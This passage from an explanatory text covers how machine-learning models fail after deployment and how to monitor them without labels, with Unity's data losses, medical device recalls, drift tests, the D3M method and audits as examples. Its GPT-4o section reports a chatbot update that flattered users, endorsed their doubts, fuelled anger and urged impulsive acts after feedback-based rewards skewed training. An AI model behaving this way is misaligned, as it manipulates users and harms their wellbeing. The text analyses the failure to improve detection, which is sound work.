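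John Riccitiello, then the chief executive, put the cost at about $110 million for 2022. That figure covers both faults and includes revenue lost because engineers repairing the damage launched other products late. It therefore doesn't isolate the cost of the bad data. Riccitiello also didn't say in his remarks what was wrong with the data, so the case doesn't show whether a simple check would have caught the problem.

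Bad training data can keep costing a company money after the company has found it. Unity's revenue growth slowed in February and March, but it expected about 60% of the $110 million loss in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. It had to rebuild the data, retrain and improve the models, and then wait for customers to spend more again. Riccitiello said the company had built "more for growth and less for resiliency" and was now installing systems to monitor its data, raise alerts and recover from faults.

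### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The trouble with OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had a different source, probably the real opinions of users. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal, based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, to those that score the model's answers during training.

A thumbs-down usually means that something was wrong with an answer, so the signal is useful. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such flattery. It called this an early assessment and suspected a combination of changes, including the use of fresher data and of the model's memory of earlier conversations. It reported no experiment that separated their effects, so how much the thumbs ratings contributed is unknown.

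Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called that decision wrong.

The trial with users had a weakness like that of the test set with the mislabelled invoices, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had trained the model. If users rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a trial. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting slow effects. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes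 over time.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and internal signals, including user feedback, had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure affected a great many conversations.

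### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls of medical devices give a broader view of failures after release, but little information about their causes. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, which doesn't require tests on new patients before sale.

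*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers recalled 43 of 903 devices, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one.

Whether the missing studies explain this difference is less certain. After adjusting for other features of the devices, Lee and colleagues found that those without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found only a weak association between missing information about such studies and recalls, with a hazard ratio of 1.39 and a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52.

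The number of these failures that began with bad training data is unknown. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 162 recalls by recorded root cause. Software design accounted for 42%, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. The list of causes has no entry for training data, and its "labeling" entries refer to product labels. A recall of a model trained on wrong diagnoses might be listed under software design.

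Many software recalls are unrelated to machine learning. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software problems, and its examples include lost scans and scans sent to several patients. A recall also requires someone to notice a fault, so a model that misses the same kind of patient at every hospital may never appear in these figures.

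### Testing whether the inputs have changed

The easiest way to monitor a model is to compare its live inputs with older ones, because this doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. One such drift test trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from live ones, then tries it on a balanced set of unseen examples. If it gets about half of them right, it has found no difference. If it gets 62 out of 100 right, the inputs have probably changed, since guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time.

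Drift tests are good at finding a broken data feed. If a hospital's software starts sending weights in pounds instead of kilograms, the change shows up at once. Testing the model's outputs can also help, for example when the share of emails classified as spam suddenly doubles.

But a change in the inputs needn't make the predictions worse. With a million emails in each of two months, a drift test will easily detect that the share with attachments has risen from 10% to 10.2%, which probably makes no difference to the filter. Predictions can also get worse when the inputs seem almost unchanged. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new pictures that researchers collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10. The two sets look alike, and drift tests on small samples hardly detect the change, yet many models trained on CIFAR-10 are somewhat less accurate on the new pictures.

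### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A second approach uses the probabilities that the model gives to its own predictions. If they are well calibrated, predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and the average confidence on m live inputs estimates the accuracy:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{k}\, p_k(x_i)$$

If a filter is 99% confident about nine tenths of its emails and 70% confident about the rest, its average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 96.1%. If the uncertain emails grow to three tenths, the estimate falls to 90.3%. The developer gets this warning without labelling any emails.

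The estimate depends on the calibration, which can fail on new inputs, as it did for the networks that Attri and Guth trained on random labels. Developers also calibrate a model against recorded labels, so any errors in those labels carry over into the estimate. Filter A, for example, sends every invoice to the spam folder. If developers calibrate it on its recorded test labels, its average confidence in live use will be about 98.1%, although its true accuracy is 93.1%.

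Other methods look for an upper limit on the live error. They consider many alternative models h and measure how much more each one disagrees with the deployed model f on live inputs than on old ones. If Δ is the largest such change, then

$$\text{live error} \le \text{error on old cases} + \Delta$$

The limit holds if the correct answers follow the same rule as before and that rule is among the alternatives. For a flexible network, the limit can be too high to be useful, because a network that can fit any labels can match f on all the old inputs and differ from it on most of the new ones, which brings Δ close to 1.

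### D3M: disagreement as an alarm

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method designed to raise an alarm for harmful changes and ignore harmless ones.

1. Train a network whose last layer gives each class a range of plausible scores, in the form of a normal distribution, instead of a single score. The network predicts the class with the highest average probability.
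2. Take m held-out inputs without their labels. For each one, draw scores at random from the distributions, convert them to probabilities and draw a class accordingly. Count how often the drawn classes differ from the network's predictions. Repeat this K = 5,000 times and keep the highest share of disagreements:

$$\phi = \max_{k \le K}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \ne \bar{y}_i\big]$$

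3. Repeat step 2 on 1,000 samples of held-out inputs to learn which values of φ are normal.
4. In live use, calculate φ for m new inputs and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the normal values.

Here ȳ is the network's prediction and ŷ is the class drawn at random. Once the normal values are stored, the monitor no longer needs the training data, which helps when the data are confidential patient records. The method draws new scores separately for every input, so φ rises mainly when the model has low confidence on many inputs, and a mistake made with full confidence hardly changes φ.

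The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version for two classes, which searches through all models that fit the training distribution as well as the deployed one. They also assume that the same input still has the same correct answer. Under a harmless change, the rate of false alarms then stays close to the chosen level, such as 10%. Under a harmful one, leaving out a factor that depends mainly on the chosen error rates, the number of live inputs needed is of the order

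$$\frac{d_p + \ln(1/\beta)}{(\xi - 2\varepsilon_f)^2}$$

where d_p measures the flexibility of the models in the search, β is the accepted chance of missing the change, and ε_f is the deployed model's error before the change. ξ is the largest rise in disagreement between old and live inputs. If the model was wrong on 5% of the old cases, disagreement has to rise by more than 10 percentage points before the formula promises anything. There are also harmful changes that the method can't detect reliably with any number of inputs, because the models already disagreed at least as much on the old ones.

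The experiments used three changes known to reduce accuracy. The heart patients and tissue images came from new hospitals. The table shows the percentage of samples that triggered an alarm, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. Each sample contained 50 inputs, except in the last row.

| Method | Heart patients | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the model's outputs | 46 | 12 | 87 |
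| Classifier that separates old from new inputs | 98 | 4 | 59 |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82 | 83 | 96 |
| D3M | 69 | 74 | 99 |
| D3M with 200 inputs | 99 | 99 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the two drift tests raised alarms about as rarely as they would have if the data had not changed, while both disagreement methods, Detectron and D3M, usually detected the change. Detectron often did better than D3M, but it needs the training data and has to train more models during monitoring.

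D3M's figures somewhat overstate how well it would work in live use. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well they detected these same changes, and a hospital can't tune an alarm on a change that hasn't happened yet. They also left out runs with too many false alarms on familiar data. Results varied a lot between the remaining runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart patients at 50 inputs.

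A further test used the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data up to mid-2017 lost little or no performance between 2018 and 2021, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the methods it was compared with. The researchers also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the live data. Performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew, and every method detected the change. (One sentence in the paper's appendix swaps the harmful and the harmless change, probably by mistake.) On the hospital data, D3M was therefore better than the other methods at avoiding false alarms, but not clearly better at detecting the harmful change. That change was extreme, since 0.8% of the younger group died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the older group.

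### Label noise and unfamiliar inputs

Some models abstain when an input resembles nothing in their training data, but wrong training labels can weaken this safeguard. Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, studied BCOPS, a method that returns a set of possible classes for each input. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the true class for inputs from known classes, in this case 95% of the time. If an input is too unlike every known class, the set is empty and the model abstains.

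In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested it on the digits 0 to 9. It should have abstained on every 6, 7, 8 and 9. The researchers replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, and did the same with two artificial data sets. In all three experiments, the model abstained much less often on unfamiliar cases as the share of random labels rose from zero to 10%. The abstention rate recovered when the share rose further.

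A likely reason for the initial drop is that wrong labels make each class look more varied. If a tenth of the examples labelled "3" show other digits, a rule that accepts 95% of the examples with that label must accept at least half of the wrong ones. Such a loose rule will also accept some unfamiliar shapes. The recovery is harder to explain, except in the experiment with two classes, where replacing nearly all labels with the opposite ones just swaps the class names.

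The usual check would have missed the damage, because the sets for the digits still contained the true class at about the promised rate or slightly above it. They may have done so only because they had grown to include most of the classes. The study covers only random errors and one method, so it doesn't show how large the effect is elsewhere.

### Audits and staged release

An audit compares a model's predictions with the correct answers for a random sample of live cases. With filter A, an audit of 400 emails would find about 28 wrong predictions, rather than the 8 expected from its test score. Checking the emails at 30 seconds each takes less than three and a half hours. A company that checks 50 emails a week would need eight weeks to check 400.

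Auditors have to choose cases at random. Complaints cover only the mistakes that users notice, and a sample of the model's least confident predictions would leave out the invoices, because filter A is confident about them. Random samples can easily miss rare cases, which is the reason for the rule of three. If a subgroup makes up one in a thousand cases, an audit of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none of them. If auditors oversample known subgroups, they must give those cases less weight when they estimate overall accuracy.

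Staged release limits the number of people a failure can reach. The developer gives the new version to a small share of users first and extends it to more if nothing goes wrong. A failure that affects one conversation in 10,000 has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 conversations, but somebody must also recognise it. OpenAI tried its update on a small group first, but the measures it used wrongly favoured releasing it. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release, to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the ratings are good, and in some cases to add an early trial for volunteers.

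### What can be known without correct answers

Suppose two companies receive the same 10,000 emails and both use filter A, which marks all 500 invoices among them as spam. Recipients at the first company regard the invoices as spam, so the filter is 98.1% accurate there. Recipients at the second want their invoices, so it is only 93.1% accurate. The inputs, predictions, confidence and disagreement between models are identical at both companies. Any monitor that uses only these quantities gives the same result for both, so it can't detect that the filter is less accurate at the second.

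Even without labels, operators can prove that some errors exist by comparing two models' answers. When the models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 10% of such questions, their error rates add up to at least 10%, so at least one model is wrong on 5% or more. But agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

The table applies this to the main kinds of error. "Changed answers" means the same input now has a different correct answer. The systematic error is one the model has learned, like the rule about invoices.

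| Monitor | Unfamiliar inputs or a broken data feed | Changed answers | Random label errors the model has fitted | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-drift test | Often, with false alarms | No | No | No |
| Average confidence | If confidence falls | No | Unreliable | No |
| Disagreement between models | If the models differ on the new inputs | No | Partly, if they learned from different examples | No |
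| Staged release judged by user ratings | If users notice | If users notice | If users notice | No, if the ratings share the error |
| Random audit under the old instructions | Yes | If the instructions still fit | Yes | No |
| Random audit with independent answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later outcomes | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Yes, if the outcomes don't repeat it |

Each "yes" assumes there are enough cases of the kind the model gets wrong. The last column is mostly "no" because a systematic error causes no drift. The invoices look the same in live use as they did in training, the filter is as confident about them as before, and other models trained on the same labels agree with it. Finding the mistake requires correct outcomes or reviewers who don't follow the faulty instruction.

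Even real outcomes can mislead, because people act on predictions. If doctors treat every patient whom a model flags and the treatment works, few of those patients die, and the correct warnings look like false alarms. A model retrained on these outcomes could predict low risk for similar patients, much as the pneumonia records made asthma look harmless. At the start, a hospital can avoid this by hiding a new model's predictions from staff for a few weeks and then comparing them with what happened to the patients.
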